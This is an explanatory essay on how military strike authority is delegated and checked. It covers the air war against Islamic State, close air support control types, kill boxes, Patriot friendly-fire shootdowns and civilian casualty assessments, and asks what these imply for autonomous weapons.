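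The early air war against Islamic State may be a case of outdated guidance. The military analyst Benjamin Lambeth argues in *Gradualism to a Fault* (Air & Space Forces Magazine, 2021) that American leaders mistook the group for a revived Iraqi insurgency and imposed rules meant for a different kind of war. American commanders also approved planned attacks so slowly that Islamic State moved the targeted oil trucks, weapons and cash first, according to War on the Rocks.

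### Who could approve strikes in Iraq and Syria?

During the first year of that war, which began in August 2014, US Central Command's headquarters in Florida had to approve any strike that might cause significant civilian casualties. The first big change came in September 2015, according to Lambeth, when Central Command received permission to delegate more of this authority to Lieutenant General Sean MacFarland, the task force commander. MacFarland passed it down to the one-star generals overseeing two *strike cells*, the operations centres in Baghdad and Erbil that handled strikes. About a year later, his successor, Stephen Townsend, extended it to colonels. Lambeth writes that this finally provided enough approving officers to cover 24 hours a day. A RAND study later suggested that joint doctrine might adopt the strike cell, according to Air Force Times' *Air war against ISIS holds lessons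 for future battles* (2021).

The military described the change more cautiously in public. In April 2016 a spokesman, Colonel Steve Warren, called it "incremental" and said the task force commander or his deputy could now decide, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Changing the Rules of Engagement*. But he told Military Times, in *New rules in place for risking civilian casualties in Iraq* (2016), that lower-ranking officers could decide in some cases, depending on how many civilians the military believed were at risk.

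Warren explained that delegation could also depend on the type of target. For example, once a higher headquarters had seen enough similar strikes on oil trucks, it might stop asking to review them. Repeated decisions about particular trucks could thus become standing permission to attack trucks of that kind.

Such a category doesn't determine who will be near a target. On 11 December 2016, aircraft on an on-call mission attacked fuel trucks in Syria. The *CIVCAS Credibility Assessment Report (CCAR) for Strike on 11 Dec, 2016* (2017), from AFCENT, the US Air Force's headquarters for the Middle East, records two destroyed vehicles and possibly five deaths. The rules of engagement determined in advance how to classify unidentified people, so the military assumed that the five were civilians and judged the report of civilian casualties credible.

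The permitted level of civilian harm also changed. Six unnamed defence officials told Military Times in 2016 that commanders could accept up to ten civilian casualties in several areas. Such an area might be as small as a city block, and the permission might last only a few hours, so the limit could change within a day.

Townsend moved decisions closer to the front with a directive on 26 December 2016 and another early in 2017. Some advisers with Iraqi units could then call in air strikes without going through a strike cell. *US changes rules of engagement for Mosul fight in Iraq* (2017), an Associated Press story on CFJC Today, describes Lieutenant Colonel James Browning taking a call from an Iraqi general whose troops were under mortar fire. Browning phoned colleagues at another forward base and asked them to find the mortar from the air and destroy it. He said such a request would previously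 have gone through Baghdad. Bypassing the cell meant that fewer people away from the fighting could question a request, though the coalition maintained that strikes remained very precise.

### Did delegation cost more civilian lives?

Warren said in 2016 that delegation would speed up strikes without increasing civilian casualties. Civilian deaths rose sharply from March 2017, and Airwars counted as many as 1,062 in American-led strikes that August, according to Time.

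The timing is suggestive, but several other things had changed. In western Mosul, Islamic State held hundreds of civilians in dense neighbourhoods, amid what Townsend called perhaps the most constant heavy combat since Vietnam or earlier. After Mosul fell in July, Raqqa in Syria became the main urban battle. President Trump had also given the Pentagon more freedom to use force without his approval, although officials insisted that the rules on risk to civilians had not changed, according to The Daily Signal's *In Shift From Obama, Trump Leans on Military in Fight Against Terrorism*. A monthly death toll can't separate these causes, because that would require comparing similar strikes approved at different levels of command.

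The Mosul strike of 17 March 2017, which killed more than 100 civilians, also does not show how much of a dynamic strike is decided in advance. A general approved it, so the delegation of authority to colonels and front-line advisers does not explain it. However, he may have been using authority that Central Command had kept for itself two years earlier.

The records are especially weak for dynamic strikes, which made up the vast majority of strikes in Iraq and Syria. A senior official told Military Times that it was difficult to determine whether such strikes had trapped civilians in damaged buildings. In April 2016, the military acknowledged killing or wounding only 26 civilians with more than 40,000 bombs. A senior official who received daily briefings on the war was virtually certain that the true number was higher.

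Like the retired general David Deptula, Lambeth thinks the war lasted longer than it had to. He blames poor planning and a weak first year for adding two years or more. This is a judgment about how the war might have gone, and it doesn't isolate the effect of delegation. Lambeth himself attributes much of the later success to a shift towards planned attacks on banks, headquarters and oil facilities.

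## How much must a controller see before clearing an aircraft to attack?

When an aircraft attacks close to friendly troops, the target must be approved and a trained controller must clear the aircraft to release its weapons. US doctrine sets out three *types of control*. In Type 1, the controller has to see both the aircraft and the target for every attack. In Types 2 and 3, the controller can clear an attack without seeing either.

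GAO's *Close Air Support* (2021), a report by the US Congress's auditors, defines *close air support* as air action against hostile targets near friendly forces that requires detailed coordination with those forces' fire and movement. The ground commander decides which targets come first, what effect the attack should have and when it should happen. The *joint terminal attack controller*, who usually works in a forward position with the troops, directs the aircraft and gives or withholds clearance to release weapons. A qualified crew member in another aircraft can do the same job. A forward observer can pass on target information but is not qualified to control an attack under NATO's *ATP-3.3.2.2* (2022).

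The ground commander decides to attack. The controller mostly confirms that decision but can stop the attack by withholding clearance.

### The three types

The types of control come from the Joint Chiefs of Staff's *Joint Publication 3-09.3*. The November 2014 edition is public. GAO cites a newer edition from June 2019, and the manual was still on the Joint Chiefs' list in March 2025, but its current text is not public. Distribution of ALSSA's *JFIRE* (2023), a pocket guide to attacks near friendly forces, is also restricted. Brady (2020), an article by a military officer, still uses the basic scheme, so it seems to have survived the 2019 revision, but some of the 2014 wording may be out of date.

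| Type | What one clearance covers | What the controller must see | Clearance |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | One attack | The aircraft and the target | "Cleared hot" |
| 2 | One attack | Not necessarily the aircraft or the target | "Cleared hot" |
| 3 | Several attacks within stated limits | Not necessarily the aircraft or the target | "Cleared to engage" |

In Type 1, watching the aircraft helps the controller judge whether it is heading for the target or for friendly troops. In Type 2, darkness or a hill may block the controller's view, and an observer or a drone's camera may provide information about the target. In Type 3, the controller sets limits, such as an area, a time and a kind of target, and lets the crew make several attacks within them. The controller follows events by radio and can call off an attack.

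### One request, from briefing to clearance

Suppose a company is advancing on the fuel depot when a mortar opens fire from behind a brick barn 600 metres to the north. The company commander decides to attack the mortar with aircraft. Two jets arrive, and their crews tell the controller what weapons they carry and how long they can stay. The controller describes where the enemy and friendly troops are, then gives the *game plan*, which includes the type of control and the method of attack.

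Next comes a standard briefing of nine lines. The details here are invented.

| Line | Subject | Example |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Start of the attack run | Point Ford |
| 2 | Heading to the target | 090 degrees, or due east |
| 3 | Distance to the target | 12 nautical miles |
| 4 | Target's elevation | 450 feet |
| 5 | Target's description | Mortar and crew behind a brick barn |
| 6 | Target's location | Grid 418 736 |
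| 7 | How the controller will mark it | White smoke |
| 8 | Nearest friendly troops | South, 600 metres |
| 9 | Way out | Left turn, back to Point Ford |

The controller then adds any restrictions. Here the jets must attack from west to east, so that a bomb that falls short or long will not land on the company to the south.

The crew reads back the elevation, the location and the restrictions so that the controller can catch anything they misheard. The last digit of the grid reference gives hundreds of metres north, so a crew that hears 418 730 instead of 418 736 has the company's position instead of the mortar's. But if the controller misreads the map and says 418 730, a correct read-back won't reveal the mistake.

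The controller and crew also *correlate* the target, checking that they both mean the same thing. The controller might guide the crew's view along a road to a junction and then to the barn, and ask what they see beside it. An open question is a better test than "Do you see the barn?", because a crew looking at a different barn could also say yes.

When the lead pilot reports starting the final run, the controller makes a last check and either clears the attack or calls it off. At 420 knots, a jet covers the 12 nautical miles from Point Ford in about 100 seconds.

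### What the pilot must see

The method of attack determines what the crew has to see. In a *bomb on target* attack, the crew must find the target, or a mark showing where it is, by eye or with a sensor. In a *bomb on coordinate* attack, they aim at a measured location and don't need to see anything there. The six-figure grid reference in the briefing covers a square 100 metres across, so they would need a more precise location.

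A crew that can see the target area may catch the controller's mistake. If they were looking for a barn at 418 730, they would find a field with soldiers in it and might ask why. They would have no such warning if they bombed the same coordinates through cloud.

A Type 2 attack on coordinates can therefore go ahead when neither the controller nor the pilot sees the mortar. Somebody must still have located it, perhaps an observer on a hill, and everyone else relies on that person's report. GAO describes digital links that send such information directly to the aircraft, which reduces the risk of human error in passing it on, but the links would not correct a report that gave the coordinates of the wrong object.

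### "Cleared hot" and "cleared to engage"

"Cleared hot" allows the crew to release weapons on one attack. "Cleared to engage" allows them to start their own attacks within the controller's limits. Under either clearance, a pilot who sees something wrong may decline to release weapons.

Suppose the jets need four attacks to destroy several mortars behind the barn. The controller would give four clearances under Type 1 or 2 control, but only one under Type 3.

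The difference matters most if the controller says nothing. Suppose the company moves 300 metres closer to the barn after the second attack. In Type 2, the crew cannot drop again without another clearance, so the controller has a chance to consider the new position. In Type 3, the third attack may go ahead unless the controller notices the danger and calls "abort" in time. If the radio broke, the crew could not make another Type 2 attack but might still make another Type 3 attack.

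Type 3 lets a few controllers support many attacks. According to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Armed Overwatch*, close air support and attacks in kill boxes, areas where aircraft may attack with little further coordination, together accounted for 15,592 aimpoints struck during the month of major combat in Iraq in 2003, or 79 percent of the air attack effort. Much of this was Type 3, with controllers clearing crews to drop within a certain area for a set time.

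### The wrong fire at Masum Ghar

On 4 September 2006, just before sunrise, an American A-10 pilot strafed the Canadian soldiers he was supporting near Kandahar, Afghanistan. He killed Private Mark Graham and injured 36 others, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine.

American aircraft had attacked Taliban positions north of the Canadians throughout the night. The pilot, a veteran of 60 combat missions, had just switched off his night-vision goggles, and smoke and haze covered the ground. CP24's *U.S. probe of 2006 Afghan friendly fire critical of Canada* reports that he could see only a rubbish fire outside, which the Canadians had lit for warmth. Stars and Stripes' *U.S. pilot's error led to friendly fire death of Canadian* reports that he mistook it for the smoke and fire of a bomb dropped earlier on the target, an error investigators called "perceptual". The Canadian inquiry found that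 he had not checked the target through his targeting pod and head-up display.

None of these accounts gives the type of control, so the case isn't evidence that Type 1 failed. But Type 1 could miss this kind of error, because a controller who sees both the aircraft and the correct target still can't see which fire the pilot is looking at. The aircraft's path would give a clue, but perhaps only briefly, since an aircraft diving at 150 metres a second covers 1.5 kilometres in ten seconds.

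Within seconds of the burst, the Canadian controller screamed at the pilot and his wingman to abort. The wingman was already lining up for another attack, so the call probably prevented more casualties, but it came too late to save Graham.

The pilot told the controller by radio that it was "pilot error". Investigators from both countries blamed the pilot and called for better training, but the Americans also paid close attention to the controller, who had slept four hours in 72 and was the only soldier coordinating both aircraft and artillery. It seems fair to count his exhaustion as a risk, but CP24 reports no instruction from him that sent the pilot to the wrong fire.

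Canada later gave troops in armoured vehicles a link to the aircraft's camera so they could see what the aircraft was targeting. This would help when a pilot aims with the camera, but it might not have helped at Masum Ghar, because the pilot apparently aimed by eye and the camera could have been pointing somewhere else.

### Why the types do not rank safety

Clearing an attack without seeing the aircraft or the targets can be just as dangerous. In Nasiriyah, Iraq, in March 2003, a controller with the US Marines who could see neither cleared two A-10s to attack north of a canal. He told the pilots that no friendly troops were there, unaware that a Marine company had already crossed. The jets dropped three bombs on the company's positions, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Report Details ‘Friendly Fire’ Casualties in Deadly Battle*.

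Eighteen Marines died in the fighting there. The U.S. Air Force's *Friendly fire investigation findings released* attributes eight of the deaths to enemy fire and says investigators could not determine the cause of the other ten, so the number killed by the A-10s is unknown. Seeing the ground beyond the canal might have corrected the controller's mistake, but seeing only the jets probably would not have, because he already believed that everyone in front of them was Iraqi.

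Sensors can also mislead people. In June 2014, a B-1 bomber killed five American soldiers in Afghanistan after members of the ground force misreported some troops' positions. They also did not know that the bomber's targeting equipment could not detect the markers friendly troops were using, according to PBS's *Miscommunication blamed for deadly U.S. mistake in Afghanistan*. The lack of visible markers helped persuade people that the soldiers were insurgents.

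The Joint Chiefs let the ground commander choose the type of control based on an assessment of risk. Requiring Type 1 might force a jet to fly low enough for the controller to see it, which would also put it within range of shoulder-fired missiles. A Type 2 controller with clear drone video and precise coordinates may also know more about a target than a Type 1 controller looking at it through smoke.

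If friendly troops are far away, it is debatable whether close air support procedures are needed. Brady describes a case, based on a real strike against Islamic State, in which a controller hundreds of kilometres away used Type 2 control for an attack on a column of vehicles. The nearest friendly troops were 40 kilometres from the column. Brady objects that these procedures exist to reduce the risk of hitting friendly troops, and there was almost no such risk.

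That is persuasive as far as the troops are concerned. A distant controller may still help by linking the crew to the officer with engagement authority, or to someone who knows where civilians are. But the controller may add little if that knowledge never reaches the crew, as happened in 2015 at Kunduz, where an American aircraft destroyed a working hospital.

### Could the types grade autonomous weapons?

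Once activated, an autonomous weapon system can select and engage targets without further human action. The three types are a useful starting point for describing human control over such a weapon because they separate how often a person decides from what that person must perceive. They also show how permission to attack can be limited by place, time and kind of target while a supervisor can still stop an attack.

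Under Type 3, one clearance covers several attacks, so it might look like a ready-made model. The table shows how many human judgments four attacks on the mortars involve, assuming the crew must see each target before dropping.

| Arrangement | Clearances by the controller | Identifications by the crew |
|---|---|---|
| Type 1 or 2 | 4 | 4 |
| Type 3 | 1 | 4 |
| Autonomous weapon with one clearance | 1 | 0 |

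Under Type 3 control, a pilot still has to tell each mortar from a piece of farm machinery and hold fire if a family runs out of a barn. If software selected the targets under the same clearance, nobody would make those judgments. Even when a Type 3 crew bombs coordinates without seeing the target, a person has normally chosen each location. A scale for autonomous weapons would therefore also have to record who or what identifies each target.

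It would also have to record whether the supervisor could realistically intervene. The controller at Masum Ghar had the authority to stop the attack, but apparently learned of the mistake only when the shells landed. Someone supervising an autonomous weapon could be in the same position, especially if the weapon attacked several targets in quick succession.

Close air support procedures also depend on friendly troops having a controller nearby who can report their position and object to an attack. Civilians near a target usually have no such contact with the crew, so applying the three types of control to autonomous weapons would not by itself give civilians the same protection.

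## When is authority given for an area instead of a single target?

For attacks farther from friendly troops than close air support, commanders often authorize an area instead of a single target. They mark the area on a map, set the times when it is in force, and let crews or gunners attack targets there without consulting the area's commander each time. This removes the need for friendly forces to coordinate each attack, but it doesn't settle whether any particular vehicle in the area is a lawful target.

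### Lines and areas on the ground

The Joint Chiefs of Staff's *Joint Fire Support* (2019) divides coordination measures into restrictive ones, which protect friendly forces, and permissive ones, which speed up attacks. The table lists the main permissive measures.

| Measure | Who sets it | What it permits |
|---|---|---|
| Coordinated fire line | Usually a brigade or division commander | Ground weapons may fire beyond the line, within that commander's area, without further coordination on the ground |
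| Fire support coordination line | The land or amphibious force commander | Aircraft may attack beyond the line without the land commander's approval for each strike, but must coordinate with affected headquarters |
| Free-fire area | The commander with authority over the area, usually at division level or higher | Any weapon may fire into the area, and crews may drop unwanted bombs there |
| Kill box | The component commander whom the attacks support | Aircraft, and sometimes ground weapons, may attack surface targets inside |

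Suppose a land commander expects a fast advance and puts the fire support coordination line 60 kilometres ahead of the troops, but the artillery reaches only 30. Between 30 and 60 kilometres out, the guns can't reach the enemy, and aircraft need the land commander's approval for each attack. The Joint Chiefs call such a gap a sanctuary for the enemy. The commander could move the line closer or open a kill box inside the gap.

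### What a kill box removes

A *kill box* is a three-dimensional area that combines a measure for the ground with one for the airspace above it. The supported component commander sets it up after consulting other affected commanders, and publishes its start time and duration. While it is open, crews can attack without further coordination with that commander or a terminal attack controller.

The US services introduced two colours of kill box in 2005. A *blue* kill box is for attacks from the air only. A *purple* one also lets artillery and other surface weapons fire into the area, usually with a minimum altitude for aircraft and a maximum height for shells. The colours were still in use in 2019, but the current manual, *Multi-Service Tactics, Techniques, and Procedures for Kill Box Planning and Employment* (Air Land Sea Application Center, 2022), has restricted distribution.

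Kill boxes are for *air interdiction*, which means attacking enemy forces before they can join the fight. NATO's *Allied Joint Doctrine for Air and Space Operations* (2026) describes these attacks as happening far enough from friendly troops that detailed coordination with those troops isn't essential. It also describes missions in which aircraft search a set zone for targets.

The law and the rules of engagement still apply inside an open kill box, and someone must still identify and validate each target. A tractor or an ambulance there has the same protection it would have elsewhere. The Joint Chiefs write that designating a kill box is "not authorization to fire indiscriminately into the area", and they give the same warning about free-fire areas.

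### One kill box, from opening to closing

In this invented example, the two armoured brigades supplied by the fuel depot are driving along a valley 45 kilometres ahead of friendly troops, inside the gap. The land commander opens a blue kill box over an 18-kilometre stretch of the valley from 14:00 to 16:00.

Before the area opens, the staff should check the no-strike and restricted target lists. They find a clinic and draw a *no-fire area* around it. They also find a bridge that the commander wants to keep intact. The Joint Chiefs warn that leaving these lists out of the coordination measures may lead to civilian deaths.

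By 14:00 the land commander has decided where and when aircraft may attack and has kept friendly troops and shells out of the way, but nobody has decided whether to attack any particular vehicle.

Two jets arrive at 14:30. Their crews confirm that the box is open and check its limits, the no-fire area and the restriction on the bridge. They then find three possible targets:

- Four tanks are parked under trees, far from any building. The crews identify them as the enemy's and see no sign of civilians, so this is the easiest case.
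- A fuel tanker is on the valley road. It could be supplying the brigades or a village petrol station, and its presence in the box doesn't help the crews tell which. They have to watch it or ask for more intelligence.
- An armoured vehicle is beside a farmhouse with washing on the line. It is a military objective, but somebody has to judge whether the likely harm to the family would be excessive, and whether the vehicle may soon move away.

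The crews don't need to call the land commander about any of these, but they may need to call whoever holds target engagement authority. The Joint Chiefs sometimes allow a single aircrew to hold that authority, in which case the crew would judge the tanker and the farmhouse on its own.

The box closes when its time runs out or when the commander changes it. Suppose that at 15:00 a friendly battalion is 10 kilometres from the box and moving towards it at 20 kilometres an hour. The battalion will arrive at 15:30, half an hour before the box is due to close, so the commander must stop it or close the box early. A crew that missed the message about an early closure might mistake the battalion's armoured vehicles for the enemy's, because it had been told to expect only enemy vehicles there.

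Using kill boxes depends heavily on people tracking their status. Fillman and DeFore (2022) report in *Kill Box Update 2022* that staffs at every level still had to do this manually. They recommend putting each box on the *airspace control order*, which tells forces how commanders have divided up the airspace. At the start of past large campaigns, staffs may have updated that order up to 12 times a day, an average of once every two hours. The battalion would arrive in much less than two hours, so the news would probably have to go out by radio.

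### Kill boxes in the two Iraq wars

Planners in South Korea and West Germany drew up the first kill boxes in the late 1970s. According to *Kill Box Update* (Neuenswander, Bielinski and Smith, 2008), American air commanders used them in the 1991 Gulf War against Iraqi ground forces beyond the fire support coordination line. Each box was 30 nautical miles north to south and slightly less east to west. At Baghdad's latitude, that is about 2,600 square kilometres, roughly the area of Luxembourg. Pilots known as "killer scouts" gave arriving crews information about targets and kept aircraft in the same box out of one another's way.

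For the 2003 invasion, planners divided each box into nine smaller squares. They called every square on the map a kill box, even if no attack was planned there, so a crew might go to a kill box to refuel. Only "open" boxes were for air interdiction, and land forces agreed to keep their shells below a set altitude in them. Neuenswander and colleagues list the main recommendations made after the war, which included no longer using kill boxes as a map reference and sending aircraft to them only to attack. The name stayed, although some officers thought it too barbaric.

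The clearer definition took much longer to reach the software. A review that began in 2020 found that the program producing the airspace control order had no code for a kill box. Fillman and DeFore write that staffs had relied on local workarounds, and that the 2014 and 2018 manuals contained instructions the digital systems could not carry out. A new format, tested in 2021, let staffs send out kill boxes on the order.

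### Engagement zones and weapons-control states

Air defence also assigns authority by area. In a *weapon engagement zone*, the crews of one kind of weapon are normally responsible for dealing with air threats: fighter crews in a fighter engagement zone, and surface-to-air missile crews in a missile engagement zone. In a joint engagement zone both operate at once, so missile crews must be able to tell friendly fighters from enemy aircraft. The American manual on the subject is *Joint Publication 3-01*.

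Commanders then set a *weapons-control state*, which determines how certain a crew must be before firing.

| State | Identified as hostile | Unidentified | Identified as friendly |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weapons free | May fire | May fire | May not fire |
| Weapons tight | May fire | May not fire | May not fire |
| Weapons hold | Only in self-defence or on a formal order | Only in self-defence or on a formal order | May not fire |

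Weapons control states can't protect a friendly aircraft that a crew has wrongly identified as hostile. Even under "hold", the strictest state, a crew may fire in self-defence if it believes a missile is coming towards it.

### The Patriot shootings of 2003

That exception mattered on the night of 22 March 2003, when an American Patriot missile destroyed a British Tornado returning to its base in Kuwait and killed both crew members. The Ministry of Defence's *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR Mk4A ZG710* (2004) summarizes the British inquiry.

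The Patriot crew was watching for Iraqi ballistic missiles. As the Tornado began its descent, a symbol on the crew's radar display indicated that an *anti-radiation missile*, which homes in on radar signals, was coming straight at them. The crew sent a coded signal that friendly aircraft should answer automatically, and got no reply. They had about a minute to decide, and they fired. The inquiry found that they had complied with the self-defence rules.

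It also found a long list of contributory factors:

- The computer's criteria covered anti-radiation missiles from all over the world, and the inquiry thought they should have been much narrower and based on the threat from Iraq.
- The rules of engagement were not robust enough to stop a crew from firing at a friendly aircraft that the system had misclassified.
- The crew's training stressed quick reactions and trust in the system. Had they waited, the system would probably have reclassified the Tornado as its flight path changed.
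- The battery's communications equipment was still on its way from the United States, so the crew had a poor picture of the surrounding airspace. They also lacked one of the sets of identification codes.
- The Tornado's own identification equipment had a fault, probably a power failure, that the cockpit didn't show.
- The Tornado followed the published speed and height procedures. Had planners taken account of where the Patriots were and where their missiles could reach, it might have flown a different route.

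The planned route, the rules and the automatic classification all contributed. The crew still made the final decision, but they were judging a symbol already labeled "missile", and they had little other information to check it against.

Commanders then told Patriot units to put their launchers on standby, to allow a second look before firing. *Patriot Wars* (Hawley, 2017) explains how this failed on 2 April. Hawley, an engineering psychologist who had studied Patriot for decades, later led the Army's assessment of the human causes. Radar interference created a false ballistic missile track, and an officer at battalion headquarters, meaning only to prepare, ordered "Bring your launchers to ready." But the batteries were still in automatic mode, in which the system fires unless someone stops it, so the first available launcher fired. The interceptor's seeker found a US Navy F/A-18, and the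 interceptor destroyed it, killing the pilot, Nathan White.

An Army board recommended reprimanding the officer for failing to stop the engagement. Hawley thought this was unwarranted and a case of hindsight bias, because the crews had done what the Army had trained them to do. His earlier report, *Looking Back at 20 Years of MANPRINT on Patriot* (Hawley, 2007), supports that view. Operational tests had already revealed the misclassification problem, but the warnings had not reached crew training. The board itself criticized training that emphasized "rote drills" over judgment. White's father, an Air Force veteran, said he did not hold the operators responsible, according to *Investigation Finds U.S. Missiles Downed Navy Jet* (Ricks, 2004).

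Two of the 11 American Patriot engagements, or 18 percent, hit friendly aircraft. The Defense Science Board (2005), a panel that advises the Pentagon, counted about 41,000 coalition flights, so Patriot hit about one friendly aircraft for every 20,500 flights. Because there were only nine real missiles to engage, even this very low error rate per flight made a large share of the engagements wrong. If Iraq had fired 200 missiles and Patriot had engaged them all, the same two errors would have been about 1 percent of engagements.

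The Defense Science Board reached a similar conclusion. It judged Patriot a substantial success against ballistic missiles, but found that its largely automatic procedures, suited to heavy missile attacks, fit poorly with skies full of friendly aircraft. It recommended more operator control and safe corridors for returning aircraft.

More human control can make air defence too slow, though. After the second shooting, the Air Force barred Patriot units from firing without its specific approval, even in self-defence. Hawley points out that ballistic missiles often leave too little time for such a request. Patriot units didn't fire again during the campaign, so the new rule was never tested.

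Friendly forces have continued to shoot down American aircraft. The cruiser USS Gettysburg shot down an F/A-18 over the Red Sea in December 2024, according to Fabey's *Investigation continues into friendly fire shoot-down of F/A-18 Super Hornet*. Friendly fire brought down three F-15s early in the 2026 war with Iran, and CBS News' *Pilot of fighter jet downed over Iran was previously shot down* (2026) describes one such case as Kuwaiti friendly fire. On 4 December 2026 an F-16 pilot ejected near the Strait of Hormuz. A preliminary military assessment quoted in Slayton's *F-16 that crashed in Strait of Hormuz went down after ‘incorrect targeting’* (2026) attributes this to "incorrect targeting by another U.S. aircraft". These reports don't establish whether automatic classification played a part.

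### Is a kill box a model for autonomous weapons?

A commander could confine an autonomous weapon to the same valley for the same two hours. As with a kill box, people would set the area, the time and the kinds of target in advance. But in an ordinary kill box, as under Type 3 control, a person still identifies each target. With an autonomous weapon, software would have to distinguish the army's fuel tanker from the village's.

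Tighter limits on area and time would give the software fewer chances to make a mistake. Suppose 40 civilian vehicles an hour pass through the valley, and the software mistakes one in 100 for a military vehicle. If the errors are independent, the chance of at least one mistake is about 33 percent in one hour and 55 percent in two. A pilot with the same error rate would do no better, although a pilot who is unsure can look again or ask someone. The case for relying on these limits is strongest in a stretch of desert or sea with no civilian traffic, where this particular danger would largely disappear.

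As with close air support procedures, civilians get less protection than friendly troops, and the people driving through the valley probably don't know that the box exists.

The Patriot case also shows that having a person in the sequence isn't enough to make the kill box compare favourably. The crew that shot down the Tornado made the final decision but relied on the computer to identify the target. A pilot over the valley would be in much the same position if software labelled the tanker "military" and the pilot had no time to check.

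## Who judges what a strike did?

Suppose two bombs have fallen on the fuel depot and smoke covers the pump house. The commander needs to know whether the armoured brigades will run short of fuel or whether the aircraft must go back. Staff address this question in the sixth phase of the cycle, which US doctrine calls *combat assessment*. Its core is *battle damage assessment*, an estimate of what the attack did to the target. Staff also judge how well the weapons worked and recommend whether to attack again.

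The account below follows the 2018 edition of the targeting manual. The Department of Defense Inspector General (2026) dates a newer edition to 20 September 2024, but it isn't publicly available.

| Judgment | Who makes it | Reporting time | The depot |
|---|---|---|---|
| Physical damage | Crews and other observers report; an assessment cell decides | 1–2 hours | Did the bombs hit the pump house? |
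| Loss of function | Analysts using every available source | 4–6 hours | Can the depot still supply fuel? |
| Effect on the target system | Specialists at the regional command or national agencies | Daily | Are the brigades running short? |
| Weapon performance | Mainly operations staff | Alongside the damage reports, sometimes for years | Did the bombs do what planners predicted? |
| Collateral damage | Staff assessing the damage | No separate deadline | Did the blast reach the housing block? |
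| Whether to strike again | Staff recommend; a commander decides | With the second or third damage report | Should two more bombs follow? |

The reporting deadlines start when information arrives, not when the attack happens. If cloud hides the depot for two days, the first report could come two days after the attack and still meet its deadline.

### From rubble to fuel

That first report is usually based on one source, such as cockpit video, and may contain only "hit" or "miss". Analysts rate their confidence as confirmed, probable or possible. They grade damage to buildings as light, moderate or severe, according to how much of the structure is damaged. The Joint Chiefs of Staff acknowledge that the grades between "none" and "destroyed" are subjective. An enemy may also disguise damage or fake it.

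Even with its pump house wrecked, the depot may still be supplying fuel if its staff have brought in portable pumps. Analysts could count the tanker trucks leaving, but they would need to know the normal traffic to interpret the count. Ten trucks a day would be a drop of three quarters if 40 used to leave. Analysts must also estimate the repair time, since the brigades may have enough fuel of their own to last until the depot is repaired.

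The Joint Chiefs would ideally have the analyst who developed the target help assess the damage from a strike. That analyst knows the target best, but may also have made any mistake in its folder. NATO has a similar overlap, since its targeting centre at Molesworth both produces target folders and assesses damage.

The first look after a dynamic strike on the missile launcher is usually quicker because the drone is already overhead. A burnt-out launcher plainly can't fire, so analysts need less time to judge its function. But if the drone leaves for another job after five minutes, nobody may find out what happened inside the farmhouse. It may also be harder to tell a launcher from a fuel tanker once the vehicle has burnt out.

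### Estimates when nobody has looked

If staff have no information about a target, they usually leave the assessment blank or mark it "unknown". The Joint Chiefs also let analysts enter a prediction and update it as reports arrive.

With both bombs on one aircraft, the predicted chance of wrecking the depot's pumps was about 0.73. It rises to 0.81 when the crew reports dropping the bombs, and to 0.86 if data show that both worked properly. At that point, nobody has yet seen the pump house. A one-in-ten chance that the pump house is somewhere else would reduce the 0.86 to 0.78, and a report that the bombs reached their coordinates wouldn't remove that doubt.

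The Joint Chiefs warn that such estimates become less reliable the further they get from the attack's direct effects. An estimate of the brigades' fuel shortage would therefore be less reliable than one about the pumps. The Chiefs also want engineers, tacticians and analysts to visit the sites after the fighting and compare the real damage with what sensors appeared to show.

### What a wrong assessment costs

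If the cell reports that the depot is out of action, the staff can drop it from the next target list and use the bombs elsewhere. If that report is wrong, the brigades keep moving. If the cell wrongly reports that the depot still works, the staff could send aircraft back and expose the housing block to a second attack.

Assessment can also correct the figures used to plan later strikes. The Joint Chiefs want staff to compare weapons' actual effects with the predicted ones, so planners could learn, for example, that a bomb's effective radius is 9 metres instead of 12. The 2018 text also calls for staff to assess and report collateral damage, but it doesn't call for the check Larry Lewis wanted, a comparison of actual civilian casualties with the estimate made before the strike.

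A strike on a misidentified target can easily pass a check of physical damage. The bombs in Belgrade hit the building the planners had chosen, so the strike would have counted as a success in a hit-or-miss report. The mistake came to light because the building was an embassy, and its government could protest. When a strike kills a family in a farmhouse, the mistake may be discovered only if someone reports the deaths and someone in the military looks into the report.

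### How the US military decides that civilians died

The Department of War's *Annual Report on Civilian Casualties in Connection with United States Military Operations* (2026) explains the procedure for assessing possible civilian harm. (The Defense Department has also used the name Department of War since September 2025.) Each combatant command, such as Central Command, must have a civilian harm assessment cell during a conflict. The cell needs a date, a time, a place and some indication that American forces may have hurt people. It then looks for a matching US operation. If it finds none, it may recommend closing the case.

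Otherwise the cell or another unit assesses whether the operation "more likely than not" caused civilian casualties. Nobody directly involved in the strike may take part. But a commander or the commander's delegate approves the result or sends it back with guidance, so the assessors are not independent of the chain of command. A commander can also order a formal investigation, for instance into possible misconduct.

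"More likely than not" is a much lower standard than a criminal court would apply, but it can still produce a misleading total. Suppose a cell judges ten unrelated reports to be 40 percent likely to be true each. None meets the standard, so the official count is zero, although about four are probably true. At 60 percent, all ten would count, including about four that are probably false. Access to witnesses is important because better information reduces both errors.

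### One campaign, four counts

From 15 March to 6 May 2025, American forces bombed Yemen in a campaign against the Houthi movement. The Yemen Data Project recorded 339 US strikes. Middle East Eye reported a separate count by Airwars, and the Yemeni group Mwatana published its own findings in Costs of War's *Deaths and Human Costs of U.S. Airstrikes on Civilian Populations in Yemen* (2026).

| Count | Civilians killed |
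|---|---|
| Department of War | 153 |
| Mwatana | 208 |
| Airwars | At least 224 |
| Yemen Data Project | At least 238 |

Outside death counts are 36 to 56 percent higher than the official count, and Mwatana counted 341 injured against the official 243. Mwatana visited several strike sites and held 59 interviews for a study that also covered an earlier, much less deadly campaign. The military used intelligence, imagery and public sources, but did not visit sites or interview witnesses because the area was contested. The military argues that outside groups' information can be incomplete or wrong, and that these groups lack its planning data and intelligence.

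Most of the gap seems to come from which strikes each side counts. For the attack on the port of Ras Isa, the Department of War gives 80 dead and Middle East Eye at least 84. The official total covers only three strikes, and two of them account for 148 of its 153 deaths. Central Command was still assessing 15 other incidents in February 2026. An average of four to six deaths in each would close the gap, although those incidents may not be the ones the outside groups counted.

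In the official record, the table lists 68 killed and 47 injured near Saada, but the text beneath it reverses the figures. The total of 153 uses the table's figures, and Human Rights Watch (2026) also reports 68 deaths, at what it identifies as a migrant detention centre. It calls for both this strike and the one on Ras Isa to be investigated as possible war crimes. One official purpose of an assessment is to find the cause of civilian harm, but none of the three published entries explains why the civilians died.

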